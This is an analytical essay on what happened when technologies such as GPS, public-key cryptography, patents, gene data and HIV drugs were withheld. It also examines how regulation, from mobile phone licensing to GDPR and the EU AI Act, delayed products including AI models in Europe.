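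In *The Global Positioning System* (1995), the National Research Council, which advises the US government, predicted that this strategy would ultimately fail. Its committee argued that any enemy able to build GPS-guided weapons could also use differential GPS, in which a station at a precisely known location measures the errors in the signals it receives and broadcasts corrections to nearby receivers. Companies already sold such corrections. The US government was also funding a Coast Guard network that would correct the added errors and be more accurate than the civilian signal would have been without them. Russia's GLONASS satellites also broadcast a signal about as good as undegraded GPS.

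The restriction had even hindered the military itself. The military first degraded the signal in March 1990 but stopped that August, partly because it had too few military receivers for the Gulf War and needed to buy thousands of civilian ones. Close to 90% of the GPS receivers used in the war were commercial. The military resumed degrading the signal in July 1991.

Another 1995 study with the same main title, RAND's *The Global Positioning System*, was less critical. It found no compelling economic or security reason either to keep the degradation in peacetime or to end it. It attributed receiver sales much more to falling prices than to accuracy, because anyone who needed more accuracy could get corrections. It recommended keeping the degradation until the military had other ways to deny the signal to enemies.

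The military had such a method by 1 May 2000, when President Bill Clinton ended the degradation, six years before his own deadline. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, said that US forces could now block GPS in one region at a time and that the change would have minimal impact on national security. *Data From the First Week*, an official comparison, shows that 95% of readings at a station in Kentucky fell within 45 metres of the correct position with the degradation on and within 6.3 metres with it off. Before the change, a rescue team would have had to search an area about 51 times as large.

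Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected other explanations circulating at the time, including a wish to undercut a planned European rival and a wish to help Vice President Al Gore's election campaign. The National Research Council had hoped that better civilian accuracy might forestall rival systems, but Europe built its Galileo satellites. In 2007, the US government decided to buy new satellites without the feature, which removed a source of uncertainty for civilian users, according to its page on *Selective Availability*.

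RTI International, a research institute, estimated that GPS had brought ten American industries $1.4 trillion in benefits since 1983, about 90% of it after 2010. O'Connor (2025), in *The Economic Benefits of Global Positioning Systems (GPS)*, explains that the institute compared GPS with what people would otherwise have used. The estimate covers GPS as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the improvement in 2000 was worth. Most of the benefit came more than ten years after that improvement, when smartphones were putting cheap receivers in people's pockets, which fits RAND's view that price mattered more than accuracy.

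### Encryption that mathematicians discovered twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to find a safe way to share a secret key. With public-key cryptography, they no longer need to. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. Online banking and shopping depend on this method.

James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1969 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, based on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is very hard. It took Cocks about half an hour, according to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999). The US National Security Agency's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*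 (2021) credits Ellis with the practical method, but most accounts credit Cocks. GCHQ kept the work secret until December 1997.

Cocks's method became public after only four years, however, because Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), discovered it independently in 1977. It became known as RSA, after their initials. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, had published the general idea a year earlier. GCHQ kept its work secret for 24 years, but for most of that time the secrecy concealed only who had made the discovery first.

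GCHQ did very little with its lead. Computers in the early 1970s were too slow to run the method in a reasonable time. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the agency also failed to see what the method was useful for. An army can send keys down the chain of command, and its soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, whereas an online shop does so all day. When Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him, "you people did much more with it than we did."

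Singh recounts that GCHQ considered publishing in 1984, when the mathematics was already well known, but dropped the idea during the scandal over *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoirs. An agency can keep a secret for years after secrecy has stopped protecting anything, because its staff don't get into trouble for staying silent.

Even after the method was rediscovered, MIT's American patent on RSA restricted its use until September 2000. In 1976, Malcolm Williamson at GCHQ had wanted to go public to block a patent application by Diffie and Hellman, but senior managers overruled him.

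The US government then tried to control who could use strong encryption abroad. In the mid-1990s it classed encryption software as a munition and generally let companies export it only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Netscape therefore offered Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, but in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used idle computers to find such a key in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same search for a 56-bit key would have taken about 1,400 years.

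Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, exported its source code legally by printing it in books. American software firms complained that they were losing customers, and the government relaxed most of the export limits in January 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old, weak export-grade keys, so a policy meant to keep foreigners' messages readable had also made Americans less secure.

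### Patents that the government sealed in wartime

We can't tell from either story how much further people would have got if the technology had been open from the start. To answer that, we need a comparison group, and we have one from the Second World War.

From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their patent applications secret. It issued about 11,200 of these orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. The inventor couldn't disclose the invention without permission, received no patent while the order lasted and had no way to appeal. On 30 November 1945 the government cancelled almost all the orders. Fewer than 800 remained by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy.

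Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure what secrecy had cost later inventors. A direct comparison of secret and ordinary patents would be misleading because officials had picked out the more important inventions. Secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as the typical patent of the same type and year. (When examiners assess a new patent, they cite earlier inventions that are closely related to it, so citations are a rough measure of follow-on innovation.)

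Gross instead compared secret patents with others of the same type and filing year, and asked whether the difference changed during the war. An application from early 1941 could be kept secret for more than four years, while one from spring 1945 was secret for only a few months. If long secrecy did damage, secret patents from early in the war should have done worse against their peers than later ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, if secret patents from 1940 were 5 percentage points less likely than their peers to be cited, and those from 1945 were 5 points more likely, the estimated effect of the longer secrecy would be a 10-point reduction in the chance of citation.

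Gross found that, among inventors without contracts with the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, relative to their peers. Patents that officials had considered sealing but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself caused the difference. Contractors' patents didn't show the pattern either, but contractors could ask for permission to share their work with military suppliers and already had a customer.

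Secrecy set follow-on work back by several years, but inventors eventually picked up the ideas. It reduced citations mainly in patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, and the difference then faded.

Companies were more likely to stop patenting in a field if the government had made a higher share of their applications there secret. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and came mostly from small companies and those without government contracts. Gross can't tell for certain whether these companies invented less or just stopped applying for patents.

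Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. The catalogues included about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents, but the 1944 and 1946 editions included almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

The policy achieved its immediate aim of keeping inventions out of public view. New technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents than words from ordinary ones, but only from 1945 onwards. This doesn't show that Germany or Japan lacked the inventions, or would have gained much by learning about them. Gross therefore measures some of the harm secrecy caused but not the harm it prevented, which is also missing from the evidence on Project Glasswing.

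### A monopoly's patents

Companies can close off a technology without help from the military. AT&T's Bell System ran most of America's telephone network, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented in 1947. The government sued it in 1949 for shutting other companies out of the market for telephone equipment. Under a settlement in 1956, Bell had to license all its existing patents for free. American patents lasted 17 years at the time, so a patent granted in 1950 became free to license about 11 years before it expired.

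*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared how much later invention built on Bell's patents and on similar patents from other companies. A 2017 version of the paper estimated that free licensing increased the number of later inventions building on Bell's patents by 17%, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies.

The increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. A likely reason is that Bell still controlled the telephone network and made its own equipment, so rivals had almost no one to sell telephone equipment to, even though they could use the patents for free. Companies making radios or computers had customers other than Bell.

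Two other facts affect how we should read the 17%. Bell had been licensing the transistor for a fee since 1952, so the settlement only made existing access to it free. The settlement also kept Bell out of most other industries, and some companies may have invested more because they no longer had to fear competition from Bell.

Earlier, during the First World War, the US government seized German-owned patents and let American companies use them. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) compared the affected fields of chemistry with others and found a similar result, a rise of about 20% in invention by Americans.

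### Gene data that Celera sold

Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were racing to sequence the human genome. The public project put its data online for anyone to use. Celera charged companies for access and restricted what users could do with the data. Its control over the data for a gene lasted at most two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene.

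Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's genes led to about 20% to 30% less research and product development, including diagnostic tests. The gap persisted after Celera's genes became public, perhaps because scientists had already built their research around other genes.

This result describes only what happened after someone had sequenced a gene, so it leaves out the possibility that Celera, which had raised money by promising to sell the data, made sequencing happen sooner. Competition from Celera did push the public project to work faster. By a rough calculation, if closure cut research on a gene by 25% for good, a closed gene would need 13.3 years to produce as much research as an open gene produced in ten. Celera would therefore have had to bring the sequence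 forward by more than three years to make up for the loss. That is a long time in a race that lasted only a few years, though a smaller gain would be enough if the damage faded.

Patents on genes seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones and found no important difference in later research. The terms on which an owner shares something may matter as much as ownership. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, so scientists could at least read about the gene.

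### HIV drugs

In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of three drugs could turn HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one. A year's treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000, far beyond the means of most people in Africa, where more than a million people a year were dying of AIDS.

In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered a three-drug combination to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. A clinic with $1 million a year for drugs could treat 100 people at the old price of $10,000 and about 2,850 at the new one. Cipla could offer this price because Indian law at the time allowed patents on ways of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself.

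Political pressure then made it easier for poor countries to buy such copies. In April 2001, after protests around the world, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa over a law that would help it obtain cheaper medicines. That November, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could protect public health by issuing compulsory licences, which let other companies make a patented product without the owner's consent.

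A low price and legal permission still weren't enough to get the drugs to most patients. At the end of 2003, almost three years after Cipla's offer, only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were receiving treatment. Most patients couldn't pay even $350, and many lived far from a clinic that could test and monitor them. Treatment spread quickly once donors, including the Global Fund and the US government's PEPFAR programme, started paying for drugs and clinics. By 2023 about 30 million people worldwide were receiving it. Cheap copies, donors' money and new clinics all arrived within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

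Drug companies now license some medicines to generic manufacturers before the patents expire. The United States approved dolutegravir, a newer HIV drug, in August 2013. Its maker licensed it to generic manufacturers the next year, and by September 2017 a combination containing it was on offer to poor countries for about $75 per patient a year. The company gave up little by agreeing, because it kept its high prices in rich countries, where it makes most of its money.

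### What ended the waits

| Technology | Who had it first | How long others waited | What ended the wait | Who then gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate GPS | US military | About 9 years | Workarounds, regional jamming, a presidential decision | Civilian users worldwide |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ | 4 years for RSA | Independent discovery | Software companies, banks, online shoppers |
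| Strong encryption in exported browsers | American users | About 5 years | Foreign competition and industry pressure | Foreign users and American exporters |
| Wartime inventions | Inventors under secrecy orders | Up to 5 years | The end of the war | Later inventors |
| Bell's patents | AT&T | Up to 17 years from grant | An antitrust settlement | Small, young companies outside telecommunications |
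| Celera's gene data | Celera | Up to 2 years | A public project repeated the work | Researchers and makers of diagnostic tests |
| HIV combination therapy | Patients in rich countries | About 5 years for a cheap offer, longer for treatment | Generic competition, protest and donors' money | Patients in poor countries |

The waits for Celera's data and for RSA were the shortest, and both ended when someone else produced the same thing without asking permission. Legal compulsion was slower. The government took seven years to get its settlement with Bell, which helped inventors outside telecommunications more than the rivals the government had sued to protect. Political pressure worked best once a substitute existed. Protesters' demands for cheap HIV drugs were more effective when Cipla was offering to sell them, and differential GPS made it harder to argue that degrading the signal kept anyone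 safe.

Owners also gave up exclusive control more readily when they could keep most of their advantage. The US military could still jam GPS in a war zone, Bell kept its telephone monopoly, and drug companies kept their rich customers. Falling costs mattered more after a technology had opened than before. GPS receivers, for example, became cheap enough to put in a phone.

Seven cases are too few to measure how much each factor matters, especially when several were present in the same case. The selection is also biased, because we can only include secrets that came out. If GCHQ had never published, cryptography would look like a field in which academics were always first. Even Gross's much larger sample has this problem. About a quarter of the secret applications identified in the wartime records had not become patents by 1979, because the inventors had abandoned them or the government was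 still keeping them secret. Two, on cryptography, remained secret until 2000. Gross also leaves out patents from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, so the study can't be used to assess the harms or benefits of secrecy where the reasons for it were strongest.

### When closure may be worth the cost

Nuclear weapons are the best historical argument for keeping some knowledge closed. Secrecy didn't hold off a determined state for long. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. But even a few years' delay can be valuable when a single use could kill hundreds of thousands of people. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

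Secrecy about bomb designs only partly explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons. Between 1964 and 1967, Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. The laboratory's experts thought the resulting design would probably work. Getting enriched uranium or plutonium was much harder than designing a bomb, and treaties, inspections and alliances also discouraged countries from trying to build one.

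The commercial argument for closure is that companies won't invest in something they have to give away. The Bell settlement was a one-off that covered patents on inventions Bell had already made. A rule that opened every future invention could discourage investment, because companies would know about it before deciding what to invest. The studies of Bell and Celera are therefore better evidence about opening something that already exists than about a permanent policy of openness.

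### How closed AI models compare

Mythos and Fable resemble the two GPS signals, one at full strength for approved users and one deliberately weakened for the public. The owner can also loosen or tighten access overnight. Civilian GPS users found a way around the weakening, and AI users similarly look for substitutes.

Several organisations are building similar AI models at once, much as academics were working on similar cryptographic methods in the 1970s, and open-weight models have recently followed closed ones within months. But Cocks needed only an idea and half an hour to devise his encryption method, while frontier developers need an enormous number of chips. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons, although chips are much easier to obtain than enriched uranium.

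An inventor who gets a patent has to explain publicly how the invention works, and the patent expires. But OpenAI or Anthropic can keep a model's weights and training methods secret indefinitely. Under a law passed in 1951, even a secrecy order on an invention lasts only one year unless an agency renews it, and the inventor can appeal. The White House has published no comparable rules for companies that want to be trusted partners for a new AI model.

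Compulsory licensing would also work differently for AI. A court that orders a company to license a patent can limit the license to certain uses or users. Model weights can't be recalled once published, so instead of ordering their release, a government might require the developer to sell hosted access to qualified customers on equal terms.

The estimated gains of about 15% to 30% from openness come from patents and gene data, so we shouldn't apply those numbers to AI. But the Bell case suggests that openness would help some companies more than others. Small companies used Bell's free patents in markets that Bell didn't control, while telephone companies got little from them. Similarly, a startup with free weights could build a good product for hospitals or farms, but would struggle to challenge a frontier developer that also had most of the chips and customers.

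## What studies of regulation show about delay

Whoever controlled those technologies usually chose to withhold them, but sometimes a company wants to sell and the law prevents it. AT&T had mobile telephone technology ready by the early 1970s, but Americans could not subscribe until 1983 because regulators had not decided which companies could offer the service. Economists have tried to estimate the cost of such delays. Most AI rules are too new for the same kind of study, so the older research is the best guide to their likely effects.

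### How rules delay products, and how they speed them up

When a company needs permission to sell something, its customers wait until the regulator decides. Other rules require no permission but cost money to follow, and much of that cost is the same however many customers a company has. Suppose a rule costs any AI developer $2 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is one cent per user for a developer with 200 million users, but $20 per user for a developer with 100,000. If each user brings in $15 a year in profit before this expense, the rule barely changes the large company's profit, but the small company starts losing $500,000 a year and closes. Its users lose the product for good, even though the rule causes no delay for the large company's users.

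Uncertainty about the law can cause delay even when no regulator has objected. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of €100 billion, a 1% chance of the maximum fine is an expected cost of €40 million. If the company would earn less than that by launching a product in Europe a few months earlier, it may wait until the law is clearer.

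Rules can also speed up access. A hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic tool until someone independent has tested it, so requiring such a test can give the hospital the confidence to buy. Rules can stop a powerful company from shutting others out, as the settlement that opened AT&T's patents did. Researchers find these benefits harder to measure than delays, because they can look up launch dates but have no similar record of customers' trust.

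### Ten years without mobile phones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, spent years deciding whether AT&T should have a monopoly on mobile telephony, share the market or be kept out. It eventually allowed two companies in each city, but by then people in Japan and Scandinavia were already using the technology. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated the American delay at seven to ten years.

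To value the delay, Hausman treated a missing product as one with a price so high that nobody buys it. The loss to customers is then the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they would actually have paid. Data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas showed that a 10% higher price reduced the number of subscribers by about 5%, an elasticity (*e*) of 0.51. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the customers' gain is

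S = R / 2e,

where R is what they spend in a year. In 1996 about 42 million subscribers were paying an average of $48.84 a month, or $24.6 billion a year, so they gained about $24 billion on top of what they paid. A curved demand line, on which some people would keep paying at very high prices, gave about $50 billion.

Hausman then estimated what Americans lost in 1983 by not having the service, which could have been available for ten years by then. Assuming prices 50% higher than in 1994, he put that year's loss at $33.5 billion, or $16.7 billion if demand was also half as great. He estimated the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion.

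The step back to 1983 is the weakest part of the estimate. Motorola's first handheld phone cost $3,995 that year, so it is hard to believe that demand would have been half what it was in 1994. Ariel Pakes, an economist who commented on the paper, found the losses convincing and very large, but pointed out that Hausman had not asked whether the delay had any benefits. Two competitors in each city probably kept prices lower than a monopoly would have. But the FCC could have chosen two competitors in 1975, so this benefit did not require the delay.

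Decisions by the FCC and a court delayed voicemail from local telephone companies by five to seven years. Hausman's main estimate of the loss was $1.27 billion a year, much less than for mobile phones, because far fewer people wanted voicemail and those who did could buy an answering machine. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, suggests that regulators can avoid much of this kind of delay. When the state regulated its telephone company less strictly, the company created new services at three times the old rate, and approval delays almost disappeared.

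### When delay protects people

The FCC was arguing about who should sell a product, whereas drug regulators delay products to find out whether they work and whom they hurt. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs were effective. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the change. The same year, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain. He reported that nearly four times as many new drugs had become available only in Britain as had become available only in the United States. Critics called the American delay the "drug lag".

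The Food and Drug Administration's most famous delay kept thalidomide off the American market. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, repeatedly asked the drug's American distributor for more evidence of safety. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States. Anyone who counts only how many drugs arrive late will count this delay as a loss.

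In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than 56,000 years of life, so even their lowest estimate of the benefit was 2.5 times their highest estimate of the harm. Patients had been waiting partly because the agency was short of staff, and Congress fixed the shortage without dropping the requirement to show that drugs work.

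### Why drugs reach some countries late

In much of the world, patients wait for new drugs mainly because companies see little profit in launching them there. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, followed 642 drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Ten years after their first launch, 45% of new drugs were on sale in ten countries or fewer. Lovastatin, a best-selling cholesterol drug, reached Egypt 12 years after the United States approved it.

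In their model, a company launches a drug in a country if it expects the profits there to exceed the one-off cost of entering, which includes local trials, registration and informing doctors. Suppose entry costs $15 million and the drug would earn $2 million a year for the ten years left on its patent. Ignoring interest, the company expects $20 million, so it launches. If price controls cut the yearly profit to $1.4 million, it expects only $14 million and does not launch. Even without price controls, it would not launch if the patent had only five years left, because it would expect only $10 million.

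The data fit this account. Price controls lengthened the wait for a drug by about 25%, which would turn a four-year wait into five years. Long patents on the drug itself shortened the wait by about 55% compared with no patent, which would cut a four-year wait to less than two years. The pattern held in both poor and rich countries.

Governments don't choose these policies at random, however. A country that already gets drugs late may be more or less likely to control prices, so a simple comparison would confuse that difference with the effect of the controls. Cockburn and colleagues therefore also used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence a country's choice of policy but, they assume, affect drug launches only through that policy. This raised the estimated effect of price controls from 25% to more than 80%. Both estimates indicate that price controls cause delay, but the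 size of the effect is very uncertain.

Some government measures sped up launches. Drugs arrived much sooner in countries that had adopted the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines or had a national formulary (an official list of drugs for doctors to prescribe). Companies may find it easier to enter a country where an official list helps create demand.

An early launch also helps only the people who can pay. Cipla, for example, could sell cheap HIV drugs because India refused to patent medicines themselves. If price controls delay a drug by a year but let ten times as many patients afford it afterwards, most patients may get it sooner than they would have without controls.

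### The apps that disappeared

GDPR took effect in May 2018. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the law required app developers to get users' permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct and erase that data.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as sharply, so the missing apps included some that would have been popular. Developers can't predict which apps people will like. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that users would eventually lose 32%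 of the value they got from apps. They also found that apps became less intrusive, although this partly continued an earlier trend, and they did not put a value on the extra privacy.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued in a reply that the study had attributed to GDPR an effect of Google's own changes to its app store. Google had begun removing outdated apps and had tightened its reviews. Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the law also covered, had no similar fall.

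That is a serious objection, particularly to the claim about apps disappearing. It also weakens the 32% estimate, which depends on GDPR having caused the fall in new apps. The study's best evidence may be its survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. Developers who had gone out of business couldn't answer, so the survey may understate the damage. Still, it suggests that GDPR removed some apps, but probably far fewer than a third.

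### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In 2023 Italy created an accidental experiment with AI. Its data protection authority ruled that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and from 1 April people in Italy could not use ChatGPT. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to its use of their data.

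The best-known finding about the ban, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), is that the output of Italian software developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days. The study compared developers in Italy with those in Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Output here means releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. On a typical day, about 24 in every 1,000 of these developers published a release, and the ban reduced that by about 12. Broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did developers who listed no employer or other organisation.

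A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). The new paper studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban's start. It found no consistent effect on the overall output of experienced developers, who did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took them a long time to correct.

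The 50% figure is not a sound estimate of the effect of losing access to AI, but the later result doesn't show that access is worthless either. The ban removed only one of several weak tools for a few days. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and anyone could get round the ban with software that hid their location. Current models also write far better code than the ChatGPT of 2023.

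*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that the shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies, and that small and new companies suffered most. Share prices reflect what investors expect over many years, so some of the fall may reflect a fear that the ban would last or that more would follow. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, also by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found a more direct effect, which was that financial analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

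The legal dispute lasted much longer than the ban. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, and a court in Rome cancelled the fine in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules, so companies still had no answer from that court three years after the ban.

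### Models that reached Europe late

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, has made the most thorough count of late launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of them reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and that the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

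Most of the missing models were not the best available. Europeans had to wait for the top-ranked model of the day only once, when Claude 3 Opus reached the EU's web users 71 days late. Even then, European developers could use it through the API from the start. British users never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and missing launches to regulation, mainly data protection law. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any of them. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

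Google's Bard chatbot is an example of such a delay. Google opened it to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until 13 July, 114 days later. In June, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in the EU, said it still had not seen the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Britain had inherited almost the same privacy law from the EU, so the wording of the law can't explain the difference. The researchers point to stricter enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

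Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that technology companies increasingly name EU rules as the main reason for late launches. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld Llama models that could interpret images from the EU and blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment. The weights were easy to find online, but the licence gave European companies no right to build on them. The companies may be right about the cause of the delays, but they also want weaker rules, and a company that isn't ready to launch has an incentive to blame a regulator. The 56 cases rest on public sources, including the companies' own statements, so the true number could be lower.

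The delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, every publicly released model in the data reached the EU and UK on time. Europeans did lose access to Fable 5 that June, but an American order caused the loss.

### The AI laws now in force

None of the main laws on frontier models in the EU, California or New York makes a developer wait for official approval. They require it to test its models, publish information and report accidents. The table summarises their position in December 2026. (An operation is a single calculation during training, and developers use the total as a rough measure of a model's size.)

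| Law | What the largest developers must do | How it treats smaller developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document models; test for serious risks; report serious incidents | Safety duties normally start at 10²⁵ training operations | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No duties below 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
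| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Full duties only above $500 million in annual revenue, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These thresholds exempt the kind of company that fixed costs hurt most. A startup that adapts someone else's open-weight model for dentists has almost no obligations under either state law. The dispute about regulatory capture is partly about whether such exemptions are generous enough.

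The EU has the strongest powers. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the European Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or restrict a model that poses a serious risk. But the duties are close to what some developers say they want. In September, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators and permission to coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) replied in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had written much of this into law a year earlier.

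The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses affect many more companies. They cover AI that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, whichever model it runs on. The EU has postponed these rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The rules now start in August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Many medical devices need approval from an outside assessor, so the AI Act could lengthen the existing queue for approval.

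Postponing safeguards in the EU AI Act helps companies that aren't ready to comply, but it also delays protection for the public. Campaign groups objected that the delay weakens safeguards for the riskiest systems (Henning 2026, *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*). If a faulty program rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant will not yet have the safeguards that were due in August 2026.

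The EU also wants to help small companies through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops a product with a regulator's guidance. Its amendments gave small companies priority in a new EU-wide sandbox but gave member states another year, until August 2027, to open their own. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), few companies are likely to volunteer for close attention from a regulator if they get little more than advice in return.

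### What it costs to comply

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost of complying with the AI Act is about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) still used it in October 2026. It matches the €29,277 in a 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. About a third of it pays for making the system accurate and robust, and about a quarter for human oversight. The study compared this with the €170,000 cost of developing a typical system, so compliance adds about 17%.

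The researchers modelled these costs by estimating how long each task would take and multiplying that time by a wage. They did this before the EU had settled the final text of the law. They also assumed that a company was doing none of this work already. A careful company would test a hiring tool for accuracy even if no law required it, so its extra cost would be lower.

A company may also need a quality-management system, a set of documented procedures for designing and checking its products. The same study estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, used these figures to warn that a small business with one high-risk system could have to pay up to €400,000. CEPS researchers objected that this treated the worst case as typical. The cost depends on whether a company already has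 a quality-management system. A medical device maker already has one and might pay about €29,000, while a five-person startup selling its first hiring tool could pay more than €220,000 in its first year. If the startup has 50 customers, that is at least €4,400 per customer.

ACT, a trade association for app developers that gets funding from Apple, argues that European rules raise small companies' costs and slow their access to frontier models. The cost estimates support the claim about costs, at least for companies with high-risk products. The claim about slower access fits some launches in 2023 and 2024, but not the launch data for early 2026.

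These sums are trivial for a frontier developer, but the time its staff spend on tests could matter more. So far there is no obvious sign that it does, since Anthropic released three public versions of Fable between June and November 2026, when California's law was already in force.

### Which rules make the public wait

The clearest delays come from rules that forbid a sale until an official decides, especially when the official has no deadline. Mobile phones are the worst example, because the long argument over who could sell them protected nobody from a dangerous product. A safety review can be worth the wait, but experience with drug reviews suggests that a government should first check how much of the wait is spent on testing and how much on waiting for overworked staff. The same applies to any law requiring government testing of AI models before release.

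Privacy law delayed some AI launches in Europe even though it did not require companies to get approval first. These delays mostly happened while companies and regulators were still working out what the law meant. Faster guidance would probably have shortened them without weakening anyone's rights. Duties to publish and report, such as California's, mainly burden the developer, but they could keep small companies' products off the market if legislators set the thresholds too low.

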